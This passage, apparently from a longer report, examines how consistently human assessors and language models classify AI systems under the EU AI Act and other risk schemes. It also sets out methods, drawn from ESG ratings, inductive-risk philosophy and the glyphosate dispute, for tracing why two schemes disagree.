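A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These assessors scored a little under 0.5. A provider would notice the disagreement more than the 80% agreement rate suggests, because the second assessor confirms only 15 of the first assessor's 25 high-risk verdicts.

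Kappa can be low even when assessors agree on most systems. Suppose two assessors classify 100 systems. They agree that 80 are not high-risk, and each rates a different 10 of the other 20 as high-risk. They agree 80% of the time, but would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is about −0.11. A low kappa can therefore mean that people disagree, or that the sample has too little variety for them to show agreement.

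The studies below use two statistics related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two assessors. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also allows for missing ratings and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff set a stricter standard of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

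### The Georgetown experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken 2021) provides the historical baseline. It reports how 361 people used four frameworks for describing AI systems, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The centre recruited the respondents in the US through the online job market Mechanical Turk. Each read short descriptions of several systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that plays Go. Together they produced 1,831 classifications.

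Frameworks A, B and C classified systems only by autonomy and impact. They differed mainly in how they labelled autonomy. A used "high", "medium", "low" and "none", and B used "significant", "some" and "minimal". C used "action", "decision" and "perception", depending on whether the system acts by itself, recommends something or only flags information. Framework D had nine dimensions, including the industry, the structure of the data and how the model learned.

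Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of a framework's users chose the same level for a given system on a given dimension. Framework C had the highest rate of the short frameworks, with 44% of classifications consistent. Its users agreed on impact for five of its eight systems but on autonomy for only two. Framework D reached 51%, but only because it included seven dimensions that the others lacked. Its rate on autonomy and impact alone was 43%.

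Two assessors would often have disagreed even on the dimensions that met the 65% threshold. If 65% of users choose one of three levels and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two users picked at random agree only about 48% of the time (0.65² + 2 × 0.175²).

Aiken also compared the respondents' answers with those of experts and found that the average respondent matched the experts on 51% of dimensions. Aiken treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency because the experts sometimes disagreed with each other, and the centre had to choose one answer without complete knowledge of the systems. In one case, 76% of Framework D's users rated the autonomy of a tool that predicts drug interactions as medium, while the official answer was low. The experiment cannot show whether the users or the experts were wrong.

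Respondents had particular trouble with credit scoring, which the EU Act lists as a high-risk use. Under Frameworks B and C, they did not rate either the autonomy or the impact of the credit scorer consistently and accurately, even though its description stated that a person makes the final decision. Another system only rated the quality of face photographs for developers, yet 64% of respondents thought it put fundamental rights at risk. Aiken suspects that public debate about facial recognition influenced their answers.

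Greater expertise did not obviously make respondents more consistent. Eleven US government officials also took the survey and were consistent on 42% of dimensions, close to the public's result under Framework C, though the figure is rough because the group was so small. Respondents were more consistent and accurate when they had a one-page summary of the levels beside them, and more consistent about autonomy when the labels described what a system does.

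The experiment tested how people describe systems, not how they assign legal risk classes, and respondents spent about 11 minutes on the whole survey. Its results are a fair baseline for how the public describes systems from a short text, but they probably understate how well trained assessors can do with a full file.

### Sorting systems into the EU's classes

The most direct test of the EU's own classes is small. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to sort eight systems into the four classes of the draft AI Act of 2021. The draft discussed four of the systems, such as a spam filter, and the researchers treated these as obvious. They took the other four from legal articles that described them as hard to classify. One was a device that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep them driving. Each person classified four systems using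 only the legal text, then the other four using a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a class. The researchers rotated the systems so that each one was classified both ways.

Krippendorff's alpha was low throughout:

| Participants | Obvious cases, legal text only | Obvious cases, decision tree | Disputed cases, legal text only | Disputed cases, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with a legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
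| 9 with a technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All 16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

If the participants used the four classes about equally often, an alpha of 0.32 means that two of them chose different classes for the same obvious case about half the time. The tree made technical people agree more on obvious cases, but it made everyone agree less on disputed ones.

The tree's structure may explain part of this. According to *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), the longer account of the study, the first question is whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. People can reasonably disagree about that, and different answers lead to different branches. The longest route has 12 questions. If two people had a 95% chance of agreeing on each one, they would agree on all 12 only 54% of the time, although different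 routes can still end in the same class.

The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. The tree raised accuracy on the obvious cases from 65.6% to 71.9%, or from 21 to 23 correct answers out of 32. The participants also worked from one-line descriptions, so some of their disagreement was probably about what the system did, not what the law said.

A larger study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), classified 106 business applications. It came from the appliedAI initiative, a German group that promotes the use of AI in industry, and used three drafts of the Act because the final text did not exist yet. It rated 18% of the applications high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, and found one that might be banned. The 40% is not a rate of disagreement, because "unclear" was the team's own rating and the study did not compare assessors.

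It can still show how much disagreement such doubt could cause. If two companies classified the clear cases identically and each tossed a coin for the 42 unclear ones, they would agree on 80% of the applications, excluding the possibly banned one, with a kappa of about 0.58. But appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, while EU officials it spoke to thought that most unclear cases could fall into the lower class. If a company always chose the high-risk class for unclear cases and an official always chose the lower one, they would disagree on all 42, reducing agreement to 60% and kappa to about 0.27.

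The team could not classify seven in ten applications in accounting and finance, compared with one in ten in human resources. One cause was that the draft's law-enforcement entry did not make clear whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the authorities. The final Act and the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines have since settled some of these questions, so the share of unclear cases should be lower today, though nobody seems to have repeated the count.

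Some uncertainty remained after the law was final. Schnitzer and colleagues gave 78 employees of one very large company a web tool that led them through the Act's tests, with definitions and examples. They watched 11 employees use the tool and let the other 67 use it alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about whether other EU product law covers their system and requires an outside assessment. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of up to 20 laws. Several of the 11 observed employees misread the question about banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result.

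Each employee classified a different system from their own work, so the study measured difficulty and confidence but not how often people disagreed. Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool to classify a system on their own.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (November 2026), Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems under the amended Act. All five rated a CV-ranking tool high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts rated it high-risk, one thought it prohibited and one could not tell.

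The experts had already seen the researchers' software classify both systems as high-risk, which may have made their answers more alike. The researchers had also chosen the scan tool because its classification was open to dispute. Two systems are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement, but they differ in how clearly the EU list covers them. The list names the CV ranker's use almost word for word, while the scan tool's class depends on whether predicting body statistics counts as sorting people by biometric traits. Two of the experts commented that the documentation did not settle that question.

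### Trained assessors and shared rubrics

Assessors agree more when they have practised together, although the available studies did not ask them to assign a risk class. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these into requirements about dangers specific to AI, about processes and about documents. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.69 overall, and kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed least on which requirements concern dangers specific to AI.

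Before the full exercise, the raters practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their differences and revised the instructions until kappa passed 0.61. They also worked for the same company and had similar training. The researchers note that agreement in such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, but does not show that they apply them correctly. The raters' score of 0.69 is closer to the best a regulator could expect from a well-trained office than to what separate companies would achieve.

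Many schemes use graded levels, so the size of a disagreement matters as well as its frequency. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on only one. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance between scores and 0.73 when it grew with the square of that distance. The same scores can therefore count as "substantial" agreement or fall short of it, depending on the formula. Most disagreements arose where documents described a safeguard but no one could inspect it in operation.

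Lawyers do not agree perfectly either. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, three legal experts judged how well each excerpt from a system's technical documentation complied with the Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just under the stricter convention's minimum for tentative conclusions. Judging compliance is probably harder than assigning a risk class, since it concerns how well a provider has done something.

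### Language models as classifiers

Software that applies fixed rules always assigns the same class to the same facts, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. In the software from the study of the CV ranker and the scan tool, a language model extracts facts from a system's documentation, a person can correct them, and an ordinary program then applies the rules. For each of the two systems, the documentation left at least 38 of the 44 facts on the software's list unknown.

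Other researchers let the language model choose the class itself. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) used one model to write 339 short scenarios and a smaller one to classify them, given the relevant articles of the Act. The smaller model correctly classified 89% of the banned scenarios and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. It put too many scenarios in the limited-risk class, where about half of its labels were wrong. Kappa between the model's answers and the correct labels, calculated from these results, is about 0.62.

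That figure is an unreliable measure of the model's accuracy because no human assessor decided which labels were correct. The labels came from the instructions given to the model that wrote the scenarios. Those instructions required banned scenarios to violate the Act explicitly, which makes them easy to spot and raises the score. The definition of limited risk also drew partly on the Act's data rules in Article 10, which apply to high-risk systems, so some of the tested model's "errors" in the lower classes may be faults in the labels. A stronger model would probably score higher, but this test cannot show that any model classifies real products correctly.

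Specialised assistants are not reliably better than general ones. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf set-ups. Only two of the five consistently did better than the off-the-shelf ones. The test measured the quality of answers, citations and style, not classification. In its harder version, a simulated user objects that the answer may be invented, and the test scores only the assistant's reply to that objection. An assistant that gives in to such pressure could put the same system in two different classes within a single conversation.

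Raw agreement can be misleading for models as well as people. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also had a language model mark 37 requirements that their software had drafted, and its verdict on correctness matched the expert majority's every time. But the majority had approved all 37, so a program that approved everything would have scored just as well. Among themselves, pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement passed on correctness in 91% of comparisons, yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13. Nearly every mark was a 4 or 5 out of 5, and some experts marked higher than others.

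### How large a gap has to be

None of these studies had the same people apply two legal schemes to the same systems. It is still possible to work out what such a comparison would have to show. The schemes first need a common form of answer, for example whether a system faces strict duties or not. For any one system, let *p* be the share of competent assessors who would say yes under scheme X, and *q* the share who would say yes under scheme Y. The chances that two assessors disagree are then:

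- both use X: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- both use Y: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one uses each: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)². Noise therefore can't explain the amount by which disagreement across schemes exceeds the average disagreement within them. Suppose assessors disagree on 20% of systems within each scheme. If they also disagree on 20% across schemes, the excess is zero, and the schemes are in effect the same. If they disagree on 36% across schemes, the excess is 16 percentage points. This could mean that assessors using different schemes give unanimous but opposite answers on 16% of systems, or that on 64% of systems assessors are unanimous under one scheme and evenly split under the other, since 0.64 × 0.5² is also 0.16.

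A comparison also has to allow for chance in which systems are chosen. With 100 systems and one pair of assessors for each measurement, the margin of error on the disagreement above the 20% baseline is roughly ten points, so disagreement across schemes would have to exceed about 30% to be good evidence that the schemes differ. With ten systems, it would have to exceed about 50%. The 20% baseline is also optimistic, because the Delft participants disagreed about half the time on obvious cases, though they had four classes to choose from.

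Finding out whether the schemes explain a dispute about a single system takes several assessors per scheme. Suppose four people classify the system under one scheme and four others classify it under the second, and everyone in the first group says yes while everyone in the second says no. If the schemes made no difference and four of the eight assessors said yes, all four would be using the same scheme only 2 times in 70, or about 3%. With three people per scheme and an even split, the figure is 10%, which is too high to rule out luck. A disagreement between two officers, as at the bank, does not by itself show that the schemes differ.

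On graded scales, a gap of one level is weak evidence that two schemes differ, because the two security assessors differed by one level on more than a third of the controls while using the same rubric. A gap of two levels is much stronger evidence, since they differed by that much on only one control in 30. Two competent people using the same scheme could therefore disagree about whether stroke software belongs in class IIb or III under EU device law.

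Many of the widest gaps come from the schemes themselves, not from the assessors applying them. NIST's framework has no classes, so it can't assign one to a CV ranker. The US exempts a hay fever tool that the EU puts in class IIa because the two texts contain different rules, which any careful reader can check. Gaps like these are real differences between schemes even if nobody has measured how consistently assessors apply each one.

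Consistency is hardest to judge for the AI companies' frameworks. Words such as "reasonably hardened" leave assessors a lot of room for interpretation, and none of the studies had a second team apply a company's framework to the same test results. When OpenAI rates a model "Critical" and Google DeepMind would not, part of the difference comes from how the thresholds are worded, but nobody knows how often two teams inside either company would have disagreed.

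## Finding the assumption behind a disagreement

When two schemes put the same system in different classes, even after enough people have applied both to rule out noise, one scheme may contain an assumption the other lacks. That explanation holds only under certain conditions, and several of the disagreements in earlier sections do not meet them.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument is:

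1. The two schemes judged the same object.
2. They answered the same question about it.
3. They had the same facts.
4. Therefore, what differs is an assumption in at least one of them.

The assumption that both schemes classify the same thing fails for the office assistant built on Astra, because the EU's high-risk class applies to the assistant and OpenAI's "Critical" class applies to the model inside it. The assumption that they assess the same risk fails for a bank's CV ranker, because US bank supervisors ask what the tool could do to the bank and the EU asks what it could do to applicants. The assumption that they rely on the same facts fails for Nolla Health's acne system, because EU device law would set its class before it treats any patients, while Utah loosens its supervision as doctors review real prescriptions.

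New York City's law does not cover a CV ranker whose score carries 30% of the weight in a hiring decision when an interview carries 40%, but the EU treats the same ranker as high-risk. The tool, the employer and the main harm are the same in both cases, and anyone can look up the weights, so the disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about how much influence a score must have before it matters.

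The argument does not identify the assumption or show which scheme is right. Several assumptions may also contribute at once and partly cancel out. It helps to separate predictions from value choices. Two analysts who disagree about how many ransomware gangs would use a new model are making different predictions, and crime statistics could eventually settle the matter. If two employers set their limits for unequal shortlisting at 80% and 90%, the difference is a value choice, and further testing of the ranker would not resolve their disagreement.

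A critic could object that the choice of object or question is itself an assumption. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue along these lines in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that people treat AI risk as an objective property of models, although it results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. On this view, even the split over the office assistant reveals different assumptions. OpenAI's framework is based on the assumption that the dangers worth classifying come from a model's abilities, and the EU's list of uses is based on the assumption that they come from what people do with a system. The objection is sound, but these two assumptions are compatible, so a legislator could adopt both. A reader has to choose between the schemes only when all three premises hold.

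### Scope, measurement and weight

Finance has a better-developed method for tracing such differences. Many investors rely on ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014 and examined why they differed.

The ESG ratings differed a great deal. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. One reason is that creditworthiness has an agreed meaning, the probability of default, whereas each ESG agency has to decide for itself what good performance is. AI risk is closer to ESG in this respect.

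Berg and colleagues divide the causes into three:

- *Scope* differs when one agency counts something that the other leaves out, such as lobbying.
- *Measurement* differs when both count the same thing but assess it differently. One agency might judge a firm's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases about them.
- *Weight* differs when both agree on the scores but not on how much each should matter.

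To separate the three, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as product safety and water, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The reconstructed ratings accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the originals.

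The researchers then used the scores and weights to compare the agencies in pairs. The scope part of the difference came from categories only one agency covered. For categories both covered, the researchers applied the same weights to both agencies' scores, so any remaining gap had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the difference to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

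The split between measurement and scope depends on which indicators the researchers treated as measuring the same thing. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had none in common, and the whole divergence would have counted as scope. In a second analysis, based on regression, scope was as important as measurement. The share for weight stayed small in every check. The split also varied between pairs of ratings. For two ratings from the same provider, scope explained 81% of the difference and measurement only 17%, probably because both drew on much the same data.

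The agencies' measurements differed even on matters of public record. Two agencies' scores for whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company correlated at only 0.59. Some of the disagreement reflected a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular companies, so a good overall impression of a firm affects every score they give it. Overall impressions may also have affected answers in the Georgetown experiment, where most respondents thought that software for rating the quality of face photographs threatened fundamental rights.

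The percentages describe ESG ratings, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for AI. But they are a reason to doubt the common idea that schemes can be reconciled by agreeing on priorities. If AI schemes resembled ESG ratings, agreeing on how much safety matters relative to privacy would remove little of the disagreement, because assessors would still measure safety and privacy in different ways.

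### An invented pair of schemes

The method is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose two schemes score the same system from 1 (little risk) to 4 (severe risk) on each harm they cover:

| | Safety | Rights | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A: score | 1 | 4 | not covered | |
| Scheme A: weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |
| Scheme B: score | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Scheme B: weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

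The gap is 1.3. To split it, we start from scheme A and turn it into scheme B one step at a time.

If B's rights score of 2 replaces A's score of 4 and everything else stays the same, A's total falls from 2.5 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so measurement accounts for 1.0 of the gap between the two totals.

B gives safety three times the weight of rights, so the weights for the two harms that both schemes cover are 0.75 and 0.25. This lowers the total from 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25, so weight accounts for a difference of 0.25.

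If misuse is added to the scope with a score of 1 and a weight of 0.2, and the other weights are scaled by 0.8 to make room, the total falls from 1.25 to 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. Scope therefore accounts for 0.05 of the difference.

Measurement seems to be the main cause. But the shares change if we take the same steps in another order:

| Order of steps | Measurement | Weight | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
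| Measurement, weight, scope | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Weight, measurement, scope | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Scope, measurement, weight | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average of all six possible orders | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In the second row, weight becomes the main cause because the parts interact. A disagreement about the rights score matters more when rights carry more weight. Averaging over all the orders makes the answer independent of the starting point, but it doesn't remove the interaction. Berg and colleagues avoid an explicit sequence by estimating one set of weights for both agencies, though they too attribute the remainder to weight. An analyst who reports that a gap is "mostly measurement" should therefore state the method used to divide it.

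### Laws that use lists

The method works only on schemes that add up scores, which laws seldom do. The EU AI Act classes a CV ranker as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, and only an exemption can lower that class. A system that matched five entries on the list would be in the same class as a system that matched one, so there are no weights for an analyst to estimate.

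The three categories still help if we look for their nearest equivalents in statutes. Scope corresponds to what is on the list, such as credit for people but not for companies. Measurement corresponds to what an official checks, such as the purpose a provider states or how heavily an employer weighs a score. Weight corresponds to the rules about which provision takes precedence. In the EU Act, a ban overrides the high-risk class, and profiling overrides an exemption. But these rules don't assign numerical weights, so nobody can calculate that 56% of the difference between two statutes comes from measurement.

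Some experts on fundamental rights object on principle to adding up ratings across rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI. The European Commission's research department published the note, dated May 2026, with a warning that it is not official EU guidance and that reviewers may judge very similar projects differently. As *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November, researchers rate the effect on each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and how hard the harm is to undo. Researchers do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. An earlier article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)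 in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), also used four levels for each right and rejected a composite index.

There are two good reasons not to average the levels. First, the levels only give an order, so the step from "low" to "medium" may not be as large as the step from "high" to "very high", as an average would assume. Second, an average lets a mild effect on one right make up for a severe effect on another, even though protecting a job applicant's privacy doesn't make up for discriminating against them. In the invented example, scheme A's overall score of 2.5 came from a 1 and a 4, but a 2 and a 3 would give the same score. Under Mantelero's method, the 4 would stay visible.

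Keeping the levels separate does not produce a ranking, however, and a research funder with 50 projects and reviewers for only ten needs one. Assessors also still have to weigh likelihood, reach, gravity and difficulty of repair against each other to set one level for each right. Two assessors could agree on all four and still differ on whether an unlikely but irreversible harm is "medium" or "high".

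The note also contains an example of an assumption hidden in a form. EU law already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing people's data is likely to put their rights at high risk, and in principle that assessment covers all their rights. According to the note, assessors in practice justify their conclusions in terms of data protection and pay little attention to other rights. Anyone comparing such an assessment with a broader one would find a difference in scope that does not appear in the text of either law.

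Employers and lenders should not confuse the research note with the rights assessment that the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to complete from 2 December 2027. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on a draft questionnaire for that assessment until 15 January 2027. It has also asked deployers to each try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials should show whether people can answer the questions, but not whether two people would answer them the same way.

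### The cut-off and the cost of being wrong

ESG ratings are scores, so Berg and colleagues needed only three sources of difference: scope, measurement and weight. Risk classes have a fourth, the cut-off at which the class changes. Two schemes can agree on all three of the others, give a system the same score of 2.5, and still class it differently because "high" starts at 2 in one and at 3 in the other. A cut-off can also hide a disagreement. If "high" started at 2 in scheme A and at 1 in scheme B, both would class the invented system as high despite the gap of 1.3 between their scores.

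When schemes have a cut-off, changing one part of a scheme and checking whether the class changes is simpler than dividing the gap. If "high" starts at 2 in both schemes, the system is high under A but not under B. Giving A the lower rights score reduces its result to 1.5, and giving it B's relative weights for safety and rights reduces it to 1.75, so either change takes the system out of the high class. Adding misuse to A only reduces the result to 2.2, so the most visible difference between the schemes does not explain why the classes differ. Starting from B, no single change is enough to make the system high. It needs both the higher rights score and equal weights for safety and rights, which together raise the result to 2.2. Testing from only one scheme may therefore miss part of the explanation.

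Philosophers of science have long argued about where such lines come from. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

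The argument can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that a system is dangerous enough to need strict duties. Let *a* be the cost of imposing those duties on a harmless system and *b* the cost of sparing a dangerous one. Strict duties are the better choice when the expected cost of leaving them out is larger:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means *p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

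A regulator who thinks missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one should act once the probability that a system is dangerous exceeds 0.1. A regulator who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 0.5. If both estimate the probability at 0.3, they will choose different classes even though they agree about the evidence.

The EU Act seems to contain more than one such judgement. Teichmann reads its bans as precautionary, since legislators acted against grave harm before the science was certain. For chatbots and similar systems, the drafters worried more about needless burdens, and kept the duties light partly to avoid stifling harmless uses. Like the bans, OpenAI's rule that a model counts as "Critical" when the company cannot show otherwise treats a missed danger as the worse mistake.

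The usual reply to Rudner is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report that the probability is 0.3 and leave politicians to decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which also takes a judgement about evidence. The usual reply has some practical force for risk classes, because a testing body can publish results without assigning a class, as CAISI does in the US. But whoever assigns the class still has to judge where to draw the line.

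The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument and also set a limit to it. In the research she examined on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists had counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. A judgement about which error is worse can therefore affect the result long before anyone compares a score with a cut-off, for example when a pathologist decides how to treat a doubtful slide. Douglas distinguishes this indirect role for values, which affects how much evidence people demand, from a direct role, in which a value serves as a reason to believe something. A company may legitimately demand strong evidence before it restricts a useful model, but wanting to sell the model is not a legitimate reason to conclude that it is safe. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which role values played unless the company set its standard of evidence before it saw the results.

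### How two agencies split over a weedkiller

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. Scientists on both sides then published detailed explanations, making this one of the best-documented disagreements between two risk classifications.

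EFSA and IARC both reached conclusions about cancer hazard, and they gave nearly opposite answers to nearly the same question. The popular explanation, that IARC judges hazard while EFSA judges risk at realistic doses, therefore can't account for their disagreement. It is partly true, since EFSA also set safe levels of exposure and IARC did not.

IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they assessed different things. IARC looked at glyphosate and at the commercial weedkillers that contain it, which include other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because in the EU national authorities assess the finished products. Some of the evidence that convinced IARC of damage to DNA came from studies of the products. The agencies also used different evidence, since IARC uses only public evidence, while EFSA also had unpublished studies from manufacturers.

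Even where both agencies had the same study, they interpreted it differently. In one experiment, researchers fed male mice glyphosate for two years and counted kidney tumours:

| Dose | Mice | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 1 |
| Low | 49 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 1 |
| High | 50 | 3 |

IARC relied on a trend test, which uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. It gives a probability of about 3% that a trend this strong would appear by chance, below the usual limit of 5%. Comparing only the high-dose group with the untreated mice gives a probability of about 32%, which is not evidence of an effect. The European assessors put more weight on such direct comparisons. They also considered how often these tumours occur in untreated mice in other experiments and doubted the relevance of extremely high doses.

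A trend test picks up weak effects that a comparison of two small groups would miss, but it also raises more false alarms when applied to many kinds of tumour. Requiring a clear difference between two groups, and consistency across studies, reduces false alarms but may miss a real carcinogen. The agencies' choices correspond to different views of which mistake to guard against when interpreting evidence, the stage that interested Douglas, though it would be an uncharitable inference to claim that either agency chose its statistics for the result.

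Finding the cause of the disagreement did not end it. In 2016 more than 90 scientists publicly defended IARC's interpretation, and EFSA stood by its own. In 2023 the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years, although IARC had not withdrawn its classification. But because the tumour counts were public, outsiders could ask whether a trend in four groups of mice should count and whether the products deserve separate study, instead of asking which agency to trust. For most company tests of AI models, outsiders get only a summary and a risk class, so they can compare the wording of two frameworks but can seldom compare interpretations of the same result.

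### Diagnosing a split between two AI schemes

The following procedure combines these methods:

1. Write down what each scheme classified (a model, a system, a product or a use) and whose harm it considered. If these differ, both classes may be right, and the disagreement is about what deserves regulation.
2. Check that the assessors had the same documents and test results, and that several people applying each scheme reach the same class.
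3. Find the provision in each text that settled the class.
4. Move one element at a time from one scheme to the other: the harms it counts, the facts it checks, its weights or rules of precedence, and its cut-off. Reclassify after each change, then repeat in the other direction.
5. Turn the element that changes the class into a statement, and ask whether evidence could show it to be true or false. If not, ask which error each scheme treats as worse.

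The US can exempt the hay fever diagnosis tool from device law, while the EU puts it in class IIa. Both schemes classify the same software and are concerned with patients who get the wrong treatment. Each scheme's assessors could obtain any fact the other scheme needs, and the difference is clear enough from the texts that noise is unlikely to explain it.

US law exempts the tool from being a device because a doctor can review the basis of each recommendation. In the EU, Rule 11 puts software that informs medical decisions in class IIa or higher. The tool would leave class IIa if Rule 11 had the same exemption, and it would be a device in the US if the exemption were removed. So the disagreement depends on whether a doctor's opportunity to check the recommendations should affect the tool's classification.

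The American assumption is roughly that doctors who can see the software's reasons will catch most of its mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving doctors a set of hay fever cases, making some of the software's suggestions wrong, and counting how many wrong suggestions the doctors accept. The mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions often misled radiologists, is a reason to doubt the assumption. But those radiologists were given a single suggested category rather than several diagnoses with reasons attached.

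Suppose the trial found that doctors accepted one in ten of the tool's wrong suggestions. Europeans and Americans could both accept that figure and still disagree about whether it is too high. A light class is easy to defend for hay fever, where a mistake usually means a few more weeks of sneezing. The same figure would justify a stricter class for a tool that also covered asthma.

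## What the schemes leave out

Comparing classification schemes can reveal a harm that one scheme counts and another leaves out. For example, the EU AI Act counts the harm a CV-ranking system does to rejected applicants, while the OCC's framework is mainly about harm to the bank. Comparison cannot reveal a harm that every scheme leaves out, so evidence of such harms has to come from elsewhere, such as records of people whom AI systems have already harmed.

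### What companies and governments list

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, published in 2024 when the EU AI Act was new, is the broadest comparison of company and government lists. It covers eight government texts from the EU, the US and China, and 16 usage policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line by hand and sorted the risks they found into 314 detailed types under 45 broader categories. They included usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, but left out the companies' safety frameworks, which deal with a model's abilities.

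The company policies, which the researchers grouped into 13 sets, agreed on some categories and hardly mentioned others:

| Risk category | Sets of company policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Privacy violations, harassment, other criminal activity | All 13 |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 |
| Unsafe operation of autonomous systems | 6 |
| Disrupting social order, offensive language | 2, both from Chinese companies |
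| Non-consensual nudity | 1 (Stability AI) |
| Discouraging people from voting | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Disempowering workers | None |

A harm could be important even if it was rarely mentioned. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, mentioned non-consensual nudity in 2024, and two years later the EU banned "nudification" apps.

The last row shows how a gap on one side can become hard to notice. The researchers had a category for disempowering workers only because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 warned against worsening jobs and unduly monitoring workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so anyone repeating the comparison with the texts now in force could easily miss the category. They might still find part of it in the EU Act, whose high-risk list includes software that monitors workers, although the researchers did not count the Act as covering this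 harm.

The government texts also have gaps. The EU's laws mention 23 of the 45 categories, counting their recitals (non-binding passages that explain a law's aims), but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. The paper counts seven categories that the EU, the US and China share, but it lists ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations and discrimination.

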